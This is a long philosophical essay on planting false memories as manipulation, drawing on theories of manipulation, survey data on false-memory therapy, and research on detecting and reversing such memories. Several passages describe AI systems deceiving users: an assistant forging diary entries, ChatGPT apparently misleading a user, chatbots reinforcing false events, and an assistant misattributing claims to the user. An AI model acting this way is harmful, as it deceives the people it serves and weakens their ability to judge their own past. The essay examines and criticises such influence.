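The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation under three headings: pressure, bypassing reason and trickery. Pressure means making it harder to refuse without removing the choice. A doctor might do this by letting a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug, but nobody does it to Beth.

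If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, it would bypass their reason by changing what they did without any deliberation. The dean's team bypassed Beth's reason when they implanted the memories, but she then reasoned from them to the values. An AI system would not need to bypass her reason at all. Suppose an assistant has kept Beth's diary accurately for years and then shows her forged entries about the two years. She has good grounds for trusting the diary, so she reasons well both when she accepts the false past and when she draws conclusions from it.

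Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a less demanding version of the idea. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The forged diary fits this definition well. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets can see what is happening.

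Hiddenness alone also doesn't explain why the forgery in Beth's case is worse than some other hidden influences. Suppose the dean secretly arranges for her to find a genuine diary entry about a happy year of hard work. This influence is just as hidden, and it may well be manipulative. But the genuine entry gives Beth evidence about how she should live, while the forged one only appears to.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) developed a version of the trickery account. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from what the manipulator thinks are the ideal settings.

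This account covers Beth's case because it doesn't require any mistake in her reasoning. The dean's team gave her beliefs that they knew were false. Her new desire to work matches what she thinks she has most reason to do, so by Noggle's standard the fault lies entirely in the beliefs that led to the desire.

Noggle's definition depends on what the manipulator thinks. If the people behind the assistant believed the forged entries were genuine, they would not be manipulating Beth by showing them to her. Under Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, an influencer is manipulative if they disregard whether their method reveals good reasons to the target. His account would cover more cases in which an AI system misleads someone without anyone intending it, as ChatGPT apparently did to Micky Small.

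*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper on these theories, argues that the trickery account fails, though it grants that the account fits many clear cases and avoids the counterexamples to accounts based on hidden influence or bypassing reason. Nagging and emotional blackmail, for example, don't seem to involve tricking anybody. Such cases are a problem for trickery as a general definition of manipulation, but they don't make the account any worse at explaining planted memories.

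Noggle's account identifies the fault in Beth's case, but Massimo Renzo's more recent account better explains how that fault came to affect her values. Renzo argues that manipulators undermine a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has by exploiting her ability to act for reasons. The more carefully Beth reasons from her false memories of the two years, the more reliably she reaches the conclusions the dean wants. A less thoughtful person might have ignored the memories and gone on seeing her friends.

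Renzo's account also covers people who do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Beth could therefore be a victim of manipulation even if Ann's way of life really would suit her. But the account needs to specify which reasons it means. Beth responds well to her reasons as she sees them and fails to respond only to the facts of her own life, so the account covers her only if those facts count among her reasons.

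The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that such cases have much to do with autonomy, since manipulated people still make their own choices. Beth did choose to put philosophy first, but she was trying to choose the life that would suit her, and false information about how she had fared made her less able to do that. Defenders of autonomy can plausibly count this as a loss of autonomy.

### Six ways to make Beth work harder

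The dean could have tried to influence Beth in other ways. The last column of the table concerns the values, memories and trust in her own judgement that she would rely on to resist the dean.

| What the dean does | Is the content true? | Can Beth see and check it? | Does it use her reasoning? | Does it damage her standpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest argument:** explains that her book is good and needs only one more summer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
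| **Selective truth:** describes colleagues who flourished on long hours, but not those who burned out | Yes, but misleading | She can check what she hears, but may not notice what is missing | Yes | Rarely |
| **Lie about the world:** says that the department will close unless she publishes more | No | Usually, by asking other people | Yes | Usually not |
| **Nudge:** reserves her mornings for research unless she changes the calendar | Often makes no claim | Yes, if she notices it | Often very little | Rarely |
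| **Emotional pressure:** sulks whenever she leaves early | Often makes no claim | She can see the sulking, but may not know whether it is sincere | Partly, as a cost to weigh | Sometimes, if it wears down her confidence |
| **Planted past:** gives her a false memory of being miserable when she worked less | No | Only with independent records or witnesses | Yes | Yes, if the event matters to her |

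Nudges are hard to classify because they work in different ways. Clear nutrition labels give people information to reason with. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, also tells the truth, but some evidence suggests that this wording leads more patients to agree to the operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

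Honest argument and a planted past both rely fully on Beth's reasoning, so they could feel the same to her. But a planted past changes the memories she would use to object, so that they support the dean. If the dean only lied about the department, she could still remember why she valued her evenings with friends and decide that she would rather risk her job than give them up.

The damage to a person's standpoint varies in degree. Someone with a false belief about egg salad keeps almost all of hers. Mele's brainwashers do more severe damage to Beth's by erasing her values, although they leave her with memories that might make her suspicious. Gaslighting can also damage a person's standpoint without planting a false belief about any particular event, because someone who distrusts her own judgement may give up good objections.

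### Is it only lying about a special subject?

One could reasonably say that planting false beliefs about someone's past is just lying to them about themselves. Noggle treats lying as one form of manipulation, and the dean's team gave Beth false beliefs on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. If people have a right not to be deceived, that right may be enough to explain why planting such beliefs is wrong.

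Lies about other subjects can also transform someone's life. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, which Noggle uses as an example, Iago convinces Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago does this with hints and misleading evidence, without needing to alter any of Othello's memories.

But Othello could still have weighed what he remembered of Desdemona against Iago's story. People detect lies partly by comparing them with what they already know, and a planted memory changes some of what they compare against. It can also make later lies more convincing. If Beth falsely remembers being miserable when she worked less, she will have less reason to doubt a dean who tells her that people like her need to keep busy.

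A person can also lose memories of her past without anyone telling her anything false. *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022) discusses truthfulness as an ethical concern about erasing unwanted memories. If the dean's team had erased Beth's memories of the years when she was happiest with her friends, she might have reasoned her way to the same conclusion without acquiring any false memories, and it would be a stretch to call that erasure a lie.

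These arguments don't show that false claims about someone's past are always worse than other lies. Parents who falsely tell an adopted child that they are his biological parents can mislead him deeply about who he is without altering any of his memories, since he has none of his birth. By contrast, a false memory of a picnic may do no harm. Planting beliefs in someone about their own past is usually a form of deception, and it involves a further wrong when it takes away something the person needs to recognise and resist deception.

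Gibert could accept this by saying that the further wrong infringes a further right, perhaps a right to mental integrity. She would then have to give independent grounds for believing in that right, since inventing one for each difficult case would make her theory impossible to refute.

### Is ordinary memory already too inaccurate?

Beth's real memories were never an exact record. She has probably forgotten most of her evenings with friends and improved others in the retelling. People also alter their memories to suit themselves. If everyone reasons from partly false memories, it may seem arbitrary to object to one more error.

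This argument resembles Cyr's point that nobody chooses the character they start with. Frankfurt similarly thought it irrelevant to a person's responsibility whether natural forces or a manipulator had shaped their character. But his claim is about how to judge the person whose character has changed, so it doesn't show that the manipulator did nothing wrong.

The fact that everyone misremembers does not entitle the dean to plant an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from a debate about nudges. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't make it acceptable for him to push a rival out of the door on purpose to make the rival late for a job interview.

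Planted errors can also do more damage than the same number of ordinary ones. Suppose that Beth has nine memories that bear on whether long hours suit her, that each has an 80% chance of pointing to the right answer, and that she goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, at least five of the nine memories will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that someone replaces a few of them with false memories that all point to the wrong answer. With four replaced, Beth will reach the right answer only if all five of the others are right:

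0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

| Memories replaced | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 33% |

Ordinary memory errors point in different directions and partly cancel out, but a manipulator can choose errors that all point the same way. Inaccurate memory also makes people more vulnerable to manipulation. If Beth's genuine memories were always right, she would still reach the right answer after someone replaced four of them.

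The calculation assumes that ordinary errors are independent, which they often aren't. A person's mood or idea of herself can distort many memories in the same direction, and someone who has always thought of herself as lazy might mislead herself as badly as the dean could. Planting memories might then not make her beliefs much less accurate. The objection to it would be less about accuracy than about someone deliberately using her memory to control her conclusions.

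### Does Beth's later approval cure the wrong?

Suppose the dean confesses after two years, and Beth says she is glad. She loves her work and doesn't want her old life back. For Frankfurt, her wholehearted support is enough to make the values hers. The philosopher John Christman, as Weimer summarises his theory, gives more weight to how she acquired them. Under this theory, a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it arose. Beth now knows how her values arose and still does not feel alienated from them.

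She also has better evidence than she did at the start, because she has really spent two years working hard and enjoying it. Many people come to value things for reasons unrelated to how they began. Someone who took a job because of a misleading advertisement may come to love it, and it would be strange to insist that this love isn't hers.

Weimer objects to Christman that a person's reaction comes from her present mental structure, which the manipulators may have created. This objection is decisive against relying on approval in Mele's original case, where Beth judges the implanted values by those same values. It has less force when the manipulators implant only false memories, because she can stop believing them and reconsider.

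How much Beth's approval counts therefore depends on what it is based on. Before the confession, it was based partly on memories of two years that never happened. Afterwards, she may stop believing in those years but still seem to remember them, as some of Clark and colleagues' participants apparently did with actions they had never performed. She may also still feel that a slower life would make her miserable, even though she knows where the feeling came from. Her real evidence is also one-sided, since she has worked hard for two years without returning to her old way of life.

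First reactions can be unreliable as well. In Egan's story, Mark tells his girlfriend Julia that he used the implant to make himself fall in love with her. She replies that they chose each other, and seems content. The next day she leaves him, because she doesn't want a relationship with "4,000 dead men".

If Beth still approves of the values after living differently for a while and reconsidering them, a historicist could accept that they have become her own, since the reconsideration is now part of their history. Beth would also need to be able to give them up. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin for research, then decides to stop and finds that she can't. Her desire for heroin began as her own choice but is no longer under her control. If Beth could not change her values even after deciding that she should, her approval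 today would be weak evidence that they were really hers.

The dean may still have wronged Beth even if the values become her own. Beth had not agreed to anything when the dean acted, and she might have ended up hating the result. Consent given beforehand would raise different questions. Renzo argues that someone who manipulates a person, even towards that person's own goals, fails to treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue them.

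Later approval isn't enough to cure the wrong. If it were, a manipulator could avoid wronging anyone by being thorough enough. In Mele's later case, the kind Beth has no reservations on the day she kills George, because the psychologists have removed everything that would have given her any. Her approval that day doesn't justify what they did. They restore her values that night, and she is presumably horrified by what they made of her when she wakes up. The philosopher who came to love her work is in a better position to judge, and she may forgive the dean, but she can't give permission for something that has already happened.

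## The proposal to plant false memories for a person's own good

Beth's dean could argue that she is better off. Some researchers have seriously discussed planting false memories in patients for their own good. After the first experiments with pickles and ice cream, journalists began writing about a "false-memory diet". Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, report that similar suggestions had reduced people's interest in vodka and rum. They consider whether false memories could make people less afraid of the dentist or fonder of exercise. They also mention anecdotal reports, going back to the late nineteenth century, of therapists who planted memories to treat trauma. One writer they quote wanted psychotherapists to explore implanting "good" memories under strict legal control. Another, James Childress, thought it "morally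 perilous for a democratic society even to contemplate" such methods.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI-edited pictures might help people process traumatic experiences, for example by making a gloomy day look sunny in a photograph from a difficult period. Their experiment didn't test whether such pictures make anyone feel better.

The evidence for the diet is also weaker than its name suggests. The food experiments measured people's appetite and how much they ate from small helpings, not their weight. The suggestions failed to put people off cookies and potato chips. If this was because people have many real memories of enjoying these foods, the method would work worst on the foods that people overeat.

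### What the public thinks

Nash and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and the United States. In the first of two studies, 758 adults imagined being morbidly obese and going to a therapist after failing to control their diet. In the scenario, they talked with the therapist about childhood memories of food, and after several sessions they were eating better and losing weight. Months later, the therapist revealed that some of the memories were false. Depending on the version participants read, the therapist had planted either happy memories of trying foods like asparagus or memories of being sick after eating foods like ice cream.

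On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the acceptability of doing this to them at 3.93 on average, and of doing it to other obese people at 3.78. Opinion leaned towards the extremes. The most common answer was 1, but a sizeable minority chose 7. The standard deviation for the first question was 2.29, compared with 2.0 if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points.

Participants were slightly more favourable to planting happy memories than unpleasant ones. Reading statistics about the burden of obesity made no clear difference. People who thought false memories would change what patients ate tended to approve of the therapy more (a correlation of 0.43). They may have approved because they expected it to work, or the reverse.

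In the second study, 240 other people explained their views in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one person's answer could fall into several.

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| **Against:** it could have harmful consequences | 37% |
| **Against:** good results don't justify the method | 32% |
| **Against:** people could abuse it | 14% |
| **Against:** the patient hasn't consented | 10% |
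| **Against:** it might not work | 8% |
| **Against:** better alternatives exist | 7% |
| **Against:** it takes away free will | 3% |
| **For:** good results justify the method | 36% |
| **For:** it gives people more options for treatment | 6% |
| **For:** some people need help to control their behaviour | 6% |
| **For:** it does no harm | 5% |
| **For:** it is no worse than existing treatments | 5% |

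Although only 10% of participants objected to the lack of consent, 23% said that obtaining consent would make the therapy more acceptable, more than named any other condition. Never telling the patient that the memories were false made the therapy less acceptable to 23% and more acceptable to 7%, some of whom thought it kinder to let the patient go on believing them.

The story probably made the therapy look better than it would in practice, because participants knew from the start that it had worked. A real therapist would have to decide whether to deceive a patient before knowing whether the therapy would work.

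### Truth, duties and self-knowledge

The philosophical debate has mostly been about drugs and other techniques that might erase real memories or make them less painful. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, conclude that people should decide for themselves whether to use these technologies, as long as doing so doesn't harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and they have no duty to keep the memory.

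Changing a person's memories can harm them in subtle ways. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu describe a soldier who forgets what he did in a war and so misjudges how brave or cruel he would be in a crisis. A planted memory could mislead him more directly, because it would give him false evidence about himself instead of leaving a gap. But Liao and colleagues also suggest that open use of memory modification might usefully make people less certain that their memories are true.

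*Epistemic Innocence and Memory Distortion* offers a related defence of false memories, arguing that the mental processes behind some of them also help people gain knowledge. That is a reason to value those processes, but not a reason to plant false memories, because a therapist who plants a memory of a childhood illness gives the patient a false belief without any of that knowledge.

Some memories also matter to other people. Liao and colleagues think there may be a duty to keep memories that are important evidence for the rest of the world, such as a Holocaust victim's, unless they are very traumatic. Trakas reports in *Ethics and Memory*, a survey of the debate, that some philosophers defend individual choice more strongly and hold that victims of trauma may erase their memories even if they could have testified against the perpetrator.

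Planting a memory can create false evidence against someone, though it seldom destroys evidence. Even a false memory of eating bad egg salad implies that someone served it. One participant in the survey worried that patients might blame their parents for letting them overeat as children.

Altered memories can also affect how people respond to those who have hurt them. Liao and colleagues imagine a hospital that softens a crash victim's emotional memory of being hit by a drunk driver. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, the victim may forgive too easily. Happier versions of photographs from a miserable year carry a similar risk. Someone who comes to remember the year as pleasant may no longer understand why she left the person who made it miserable.

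### Authenticity and welfare

*Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (Erler, 2010) treats inducing false memories as one form of memory editing and compares three accounts of what it means to live authentically. The first, often attributed to Frankfurt, requires only that people wholeheartedly identify with the desires they act on. Existentialist accounts also require honesty. "True self" accounts require people to be faithful to a self they didn't entirely choose.

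In one of Erler's examples, Carl suffered years of abuse, turned to crime and shot a policeman. Doctors offer him parole if he lets them replace his traumatic memories and those of his worst crimes, and he accepts. If he wholeheartedly wants this, his choice is authentic on the first account. But the choice fails the existentialist test because he ends up falsely believing that he never committed a crime.

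Erler discusses the case of Elisabeth, whose classmates bullied her and never apologised. She dulls the emotional force of her memories and finds that she can forgive her classmates. Erler argues that her choice is inauthentic, because her resentment was a reasonable response that belonged to her character and she gave it up to feel better. The problem can't be dishonesty, because she still knows what they did.

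According to *Erasing traumatic memories*, arguments from authenticity assume that a person has a stable core, an idea that cognitive science is calling into question. This objection is less damaging to Erler, who allows the true self to change and defines it as the traits, commitments and self-image that shape a person's life. The harder problem is deciding which of these a person should stay true to. Heavy drinking can shape a life too, but few people would call it inauthentic to stop. Erler avoids calling it inauthentic by counting only cases where staying true to oneself would have been valuable, but the account then depends heavily on a separate judgement about what is valuable.

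Being true to oneself can also conflict with feeling better. Erler accepts that memory editing may be permissible if it relieves serious suffering that psychotherapy and drugs can't, but thinks people have reason to try therapy first. *The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories* argues that erasing a traumatic memory can even help someone fulfil obligations to herself, such as looking after her wellbeing and refusing to let others treat her merely as an instrument. A person who erases her own memory might fulfil both obligations, but someone who secretly plants a false memory in her could improve her wellbeing while treating her as an instrument.

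### One drinker and four methods

Suppose Tom drinks too much rum and asks a therapist to help him cut down. The therapist thinks it would help if Tom believed that rum had made him violently ill at his cousin's wedding when he was sixteen. Tom was at the wedding, but he drank lemonade.

In the covert version, the therapist tells Tom that a computer has worked out from his questionnaire that the illness happened. The goal is Tom's own, which makes this better than what the dean did to Beth. But in agreeing to talk about his past, he didn't agree to let someone falsify it. If the therapist confesses a few months later, Tom can decide what to do about it, but he still hadn't consented when the therapist lied. One of the survey's participants said that informing people afterwards means "putting the cart before the horse". The confession might also make Tom reluctant to trust another therapist.

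Now suppose that Tom signs a form beforehand allowing the therapist to deceive him about his past over the next three months to help him drink less. The form doesn't say how the therapist will deceive him. Some of the survey's participants suggested partial consent of this kind. It makes the deception much less objectionable, because Tom has chosen the goal and the person who will deceive him, and has accepted the risk of being wrong about his past. He is like a smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes and lie about where they are.

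However, Tom can't weigh a story he hasn't heard. He might have refused if he had known it would make his cousin look careless, and the cousin hasn't agreed to anything. Zawadzki (2023) argues that the ethics of modifying memory depends heavily on a person's social context, and Tom's relatives would have to support the story or risk exposing it. Tom also can't change his mind about a particular memory without knowing which one is false. A better form would rule out stories that blame real people, set a date for the therapist to reveal the truth, and name a second clinician who knows what the therapist planted.

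Signing the form could also stop the treatment from working. Most people in the Irish repeat of the mall experiment picked out the false story once they knew there was one, and Tom might spot the wedding story too. He might also start to doubt a real memory of being ill from rum that would have helped him drink less.

The third version doesn't require anyone to lie. Scientific American's *The Strawberry Ice Cream Diet* describes a technique called covert sensitization, which Elizabeth Loftus suggests people could try at home. "Covert" means that it happens in the imagination, not that it is hidden from the person. Tom would repeatedly picture himself drinking rum and then feeling dizzy and nauseous. He knows what he is doing and why, and he can stop whenever he likes, so he consents to almost all of it.

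It doesn't cover the possibility that Tom will come to believe the illness happened. Scientific American presents this as an advantage, since imagining more sights and smells should produce a stronger false memory. A therapist who wanted to avoid creating a false memory could warn him about the risk and ask him to picture next Saturday's party instead of the wedding.

In the last version, Tom asks an image generator for a picture of himself at sixteen, looking ill beside a bottle of rum, and puts it in his photo album to discourage himself from drinking rum. Ten years later he finds the picture and thinks it is real. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect this may happen with people's own edits. Tom knew everything relevant when he made the picture, and nobody lied to him, but he can't reconsider a decision he no longer remembers making.

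The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of precedent autonomy gives little support to the view that Tom's earlier decision still counts. As Trakas explains, Dworkin argued that the informed wishes of people who later develop dementia should continue to govern their care. Tom, however, can still make his own decisions, and he would make better ones if he knew that the picture was fake. If he believes it, he might tell a doctor that rum once made him violently ill, or warn his daughter about it. A caption marking the picture as generated would let him decide again each time he saw it, though it would also remove any benefit of believing the picture was real.

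### Whether an open method would work

If the benefit depends on belief, as the pooled food experiments suggest, open imagining may not provide it. But Geraerts and colleagues found that the story about egg salad briefly put off even people who rejected the story, so a reminder of feeling sick may work for a short time without belief. Tom could repeat the exercise before each party, but a false belief might keep working without further effort. None of those experiments tested weeks of deliberate practice.

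Nash and colleagues point out that some patients have improved on a placebo they knew was inert, and they leave open whether false-memory therapy needs deception. The comparison is limited, because a patient can know that a pill contains no drug and still expect to get better, but Tom can't know that he drank lemonade at the wedding and still believe that rum made him ill there. But he could know the truth and find rum less appealing anyway.

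Researchers could test this with people who want to drink less. They would randomly assign some to imagine being ill, some to recall a real bad experience with alcohol, and some to do neither, then measure how much everyone drank over the following months. They should also ask whether people in the first group had come to believe that what they imagined had really happened. A fourth group given a false suggestion would show how much deception adds to the effect, but would raise the ethical problem that the open methods are meant to avoid.

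Recalling a real experience seems especially promising, since most heavy drinkers have had at least one terrible morning after drinking. Similarly, Erler suggests that instead of brightening sad photographs, Elisabeth could see herself as a survivor who overcame great hardship. This would change what her memories mean to her without making them less accurate. Many people would have good reason to prefer such methods even if they worked somewhat less well than planting memories.

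### When a company chooses the value

In all four versions, Tom already wanted to drink less, so he and anyone reviewing the therapist's work can judge the treatment by that wish. Suppose instead that a health insurer's app plants memories of happy childhood races so that its users will value fitness more than long dinners with friends. The users never asked for this, so the insurer can't defend it as helping them do what they already wanted. Their later approval wouldn't excuse the insurer, just as Beth's didn't excuse the dean.

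A therapist could also impose a value on a patient, but therapists usually start from what the patient wants to change, and they can lose their licences. An app could reach millions of people and test which false memories affected them most, and the company behind it would have its own reasons for choosing a value. Scientific American reports that the asparagus industry led the way in research on false memories of loving a food. Planting a love of asparagus is fairly harmless, but rum companies would have a similar reason to be interested.

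The insurer's interests might partly match its users', since healthy customers cost it less. They would conflict when something made users happier but increased their medical bills. A user who loves mountaineering might be better off if she kept climbing, while the insurer would save money if she falsely remembered being terrified of heights.

Nash and colleagues asked about parents, teachers and others without professional training, but not about companies. Of their participants, 28% thought it would be less acceptable for such people to plant memories, and 4% thought it could be more acceptable. One participant objected that parents and teachers have no accreditation to lose. Another trusted parents because they would act only for their child's good. An insurer has no clinical licence to lose either, and it has a financial motive.

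Consent to an app's terms of service would be much weaker than Tom's signed form. Users who read a sentence about "personalised wellbeing content" wouldn't learn what the company wanted them to value, that it might lie to them about their childhoods, or when it would tell them the truth. The strongest defenders of people's freedom to alter their own memories would also object because, as Trakas explains, they argue that this freedom gives everyone else a duty not to interfere with those memories. A company could respect that duty and still offer the open method, in which users choose the habit they want to change, and the app guides them through the imagining and labels every picture it generates.

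## Telling a planted memory from a real one, and undoing it

Suppose Tom sees the generated picture of himself beside a bottle of rum and, over the next few weeks, begins to remember being ill at his cousin's wedding. He can see the label on the bottle and feel his stomach turn. If he wonders whether it happened, he will probably take the clarity of the memory as evidence that it did. Clarity is some evidence, because real memories are clearer than false ones on average. But the two overlap so much that he can't tell from clarity alone whether a particular memory is real, especially one he has pictured many times.

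### Detail, emotion and confidence

Bernstein and Loftus, in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False* (2009), describe criteria-based content analysis, which scores statements on 19 features, such as unusual details and corrections that the speaker makes unprompted. In a review of 37 studies, the amount of detail best separated true statements from false ones, but the differences in controlled experiments were fairly small. Bernstein and Loftus add that the more elaborate a planted memory is, the more real it feels and the harder it is to identify. After seeing a suggestive advertisement, some people came to believe that they had shaken hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland as children, which can't have happened because he is a Warner Brothers character.

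Strong feelings about a remembered event don't prove that it happened. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) asked the 123 participants in the Irish repeat of the mall experiment to rate their memory of the false shopping trip on six features, including how clear it was and whether it stirred any feeling. People who said they remembered the trip gave higher ratings on both than people who did not. A planted event can therefore produce emotion that later seems to prove the event was real. These ratings averaged only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the memories were fairly faint. But they came from one written story and two short interviews, whereas someone could talk to a chatbot about an event every day.

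Tom can't rely on noticing that the memory has grown, because real memories grow too. Drouin and colleagues report that in the experiment with the spilled punch bowl, people recalled 89% of real events at the first interview and 95% by the third. Confidence isn't a reliable sign either. *Judicial assessment of testimonial reliability after EMDR therapy*, a paper on trauma treatment and court testimony, says that a memory's accuracy, its vividness and the person's confidence in it don't always go together, particularly after someone has recalled an event repeatedly or heard about it from others.

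People have trouble recognizing someone else's false memories. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, used videos from the experiment in which she and Porter had given students false memories of events such as assaults and animal attacks. Observers watched the same student describe a real event and a false one, and judged whether each had happened. In one study, 124 observers correctly rejected 57% of the false accounts. In another, 82 observers, some of whom had only the sound or only the picture, rejected 44%.

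Shaw concludes that observers did no better than chance, which seems to slightly understate how well the larger group did. Those 124 observers judged 61% of the real accounts to be real, compared with 43% of the false ones. The smaller group barely distinguished between them (63% and 56%). When Shaw told observers that one of the two accounts was false, 65% of the larger group correctly identified it, compared with 32% of the smaller group. None of the cues that observers said they used was consistently related to accuracy. The videos showed only eight students, so the results might have been different with other speakers.

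### What brain scans can and can't distinguish

*False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw an event and later heard false details about it. Brain scans showed more activity in early visual areas for true memories and more in an auditory area for false ones, even when people said they had seen the false detail. The scans seemed to show traces of each memory's source.

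These are averages, however. Bernstein and Loftus explain that researchers need many trials to distinguish the signal from noise, and Tom has only one memory of being ill at the wedding. Pérez-Mata and Diges also found that true and false memories overlapped greatly, and that the patterns varied between experiments. Most of the experiments used word lists, and the reviewers knew of none that had measured brain activity while people remembered an entire planted event.

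A memory planted with pictures could be even harder to identify this way. Someone who has watched a generated video of herself has seen the scene, so activity in the visual areas of her brain would not show that she had lived through it.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose researchers nevertheless developed a test that caught 80% of planted memories and cleared 90% of real ones. That would be far better than Shaw's observers managed. Suppose also that 10% of the memories in question are planted. Out of 1,000 memories, 100 are then planted and 900 are real. The test flags 80 of the planted ones, but it also flags 10% of the real ones, which is 90. The share of its alarms that are right is:

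80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

So more than half of the memories it flags are real. A flag still raises the chance that a memory is planted from 10% to 47%. The test is more useful for reassurance, because 810 of the 830 memories it clears (98%) are real. The 47% and 98% figures both depend heavily on how common planted memories are.

| Share of memories that are planted | Alarms that are right | Cleared memories that are real |
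|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 98% |
| 30% | 77% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% |

Tom should therefore think about how the memory arose before he examines how it feels. If he knows he once made pictures to put himself off rum, the lower rows are closer to his situation. If he has never used an image generator and has always remembered the wedding this way, the top row may be closer.

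If observers as accurate as Shaw's larger group replaced the test, and 10% of memories were planted, only 14% of the memories they flagged as planted would actually be planted. So Tom would learn almost nothing from a friend who said his story sounded made up.

If a second test also flagged the memory, that would help a lot, provided the two tests made mistakes independently. The imagined test is eight times as likely to flag a planted memory as a real one, so each flag multiplies the odds that the memory was planted by eight. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, two flags would give odds of 64 to 9, or an 88% chance. But two tests that both depend on vividness will tend to fail on the same memories. Tom's cousin, who may remember him drinking lemonade, would be a much more independent check.

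### Planting two events and taking them back

Therapists and police officers often can't find out what really happened, so they can't tell someone which memory is false. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested whether people would give up false memories without being told which ones were false. The study had 52 participants, according to the University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers works. The participants' parents helped the researchers choose two real events from each person's childhood and two unpleasant but plausible ones that had not happened, such as getting lost, running away or being in a car accident.

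Each person discussed all four events in three interviews. Advisory Board (2021), a healthcare research firm, reports that interviewers used only light suggestion for one real and one false event, and much heavier suggestion for the other two. According to Greene and colleagues, an interviewer using light suggestion was friendly and said that the person's parents had supplied the events. Under heavy suggestion, the interviewer also guided the person through imagining the scene, praised any details they produced, and encouraged them to try harder to remember.

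The researchers then held two more interviews to undo the false memories. In one, they reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story instead of experience, and asked where each of the four memories had come from. In the other, they explained that repeated requests to remember something can create a false memory, and asked people to reconsider the events. The news site Inverse reports that a new interviewer gave this explanation, which may have made people less embarrassed to take back what they had told the previous one.

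| Share with a false memory | Light suggestion | Heavy suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First interview | about 15% | about 25% |
| Third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After both methods | about 15% | about 25% |

The two methods cancelled the increase in false memories that had built up over the interviews. When Oeberst and colleagues contacted the participants again a year later, only 5% had a false memory. The researchers had told everyone the truth in the meantime, so this further drop doesn't show that the methods kept working.

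Real memories were more common than false ones throughout, and the repeated interviews and the two methods affected them less. Some of the remaining memories counted as false may also have been real, since parents can forget that a child once got lost.

The methods worked less well on belief than on recollection. Greene and colleagues reported that about 60% of people still accepted the heavily suggested event after both methods, and about 25% still accepted or remembered a false event a year later. Getting a witness to stop describing an event that never happened is a clear success for courts, but less of one for someone worried about their values, because the food experiments suggest that belief alone can change what people want. Tom might lose his picture of the wedding and still avoid rum because he believes it once made him ill.

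### Telling people the truth

Belief in a planted memory falls much faster when someone who knows the facts explains them. At the end of the Irish experiment, the interviewers told participants that the research team had invented the shopping trip, and explained why and how memory can go wrong. Greene and colleagues asked about the trip immediately afterwards and again three days later.

| | Before the explanation | Immediately after | Three days later |
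|---|---|---|---|
| Reported remembering the trip | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Reported believing it happened | 52% | 7% | 8% |

The figure of 52% includes only people who believed in the trip without remembering it, so the fall in belief was probably larger than it looks. Recollection took longer to fade. Nine of the 13 people who still remembered the trip straight after the explanation no longer believed in it, much as Piaget went on "remembering" his kidnapper. Three days later, only two people both remembered the trip and believed in it, and they may really have got lost on another occasion.

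Participants with richer memories of the trip were more likely to keep them. One who still half believed in the trip thought this was because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". People who have discussed a false event with a chatbot for months could therefore find the memory harder to give up. They might also have nobody to correct them, since the company that runs the chatbot may not know that it said anything false.

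### When the false report seems to come from oneself

An assistant can present a false claim as something the user said earlier, instead of as a relative's story. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues tested this kind of suggestion in *Trained but still tricked* (2025). About 300 people, most of them Belgian students, indicated which of 20 events had happened to them in childhood. A week later, the researchers sent each person five events and told them they had confirmed all five, when they had actually denied one, such as breaking something valuable in a shop. After imagining the denied event, 18% said they believed it had happened or remembered it.

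The next day, half of the participants watched a video about false memories and practised distinguishing what they had seen from what they had heard or imagined. The others learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. The training made no difference. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the others accepted the false event.

Bücken and colleagues suggest that such events are hard to identify because the claim doesn't seem to come from someone else. They also wonder whether the exercises were too easy for adults. Another possible reason is that 28 of the 35 trained people who accepted the false event believed it had happened without clearly remembering it, and Oeberst's methods had also mostly failed to remove belief.

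To catch this kind of error, a person would need to ask herself whether she remembers telling the assistant about the event or only remembers the assistant saying that she had. Asking whether the memory came from a photograph or a relative will not catch it.

### The risk of doubting real events

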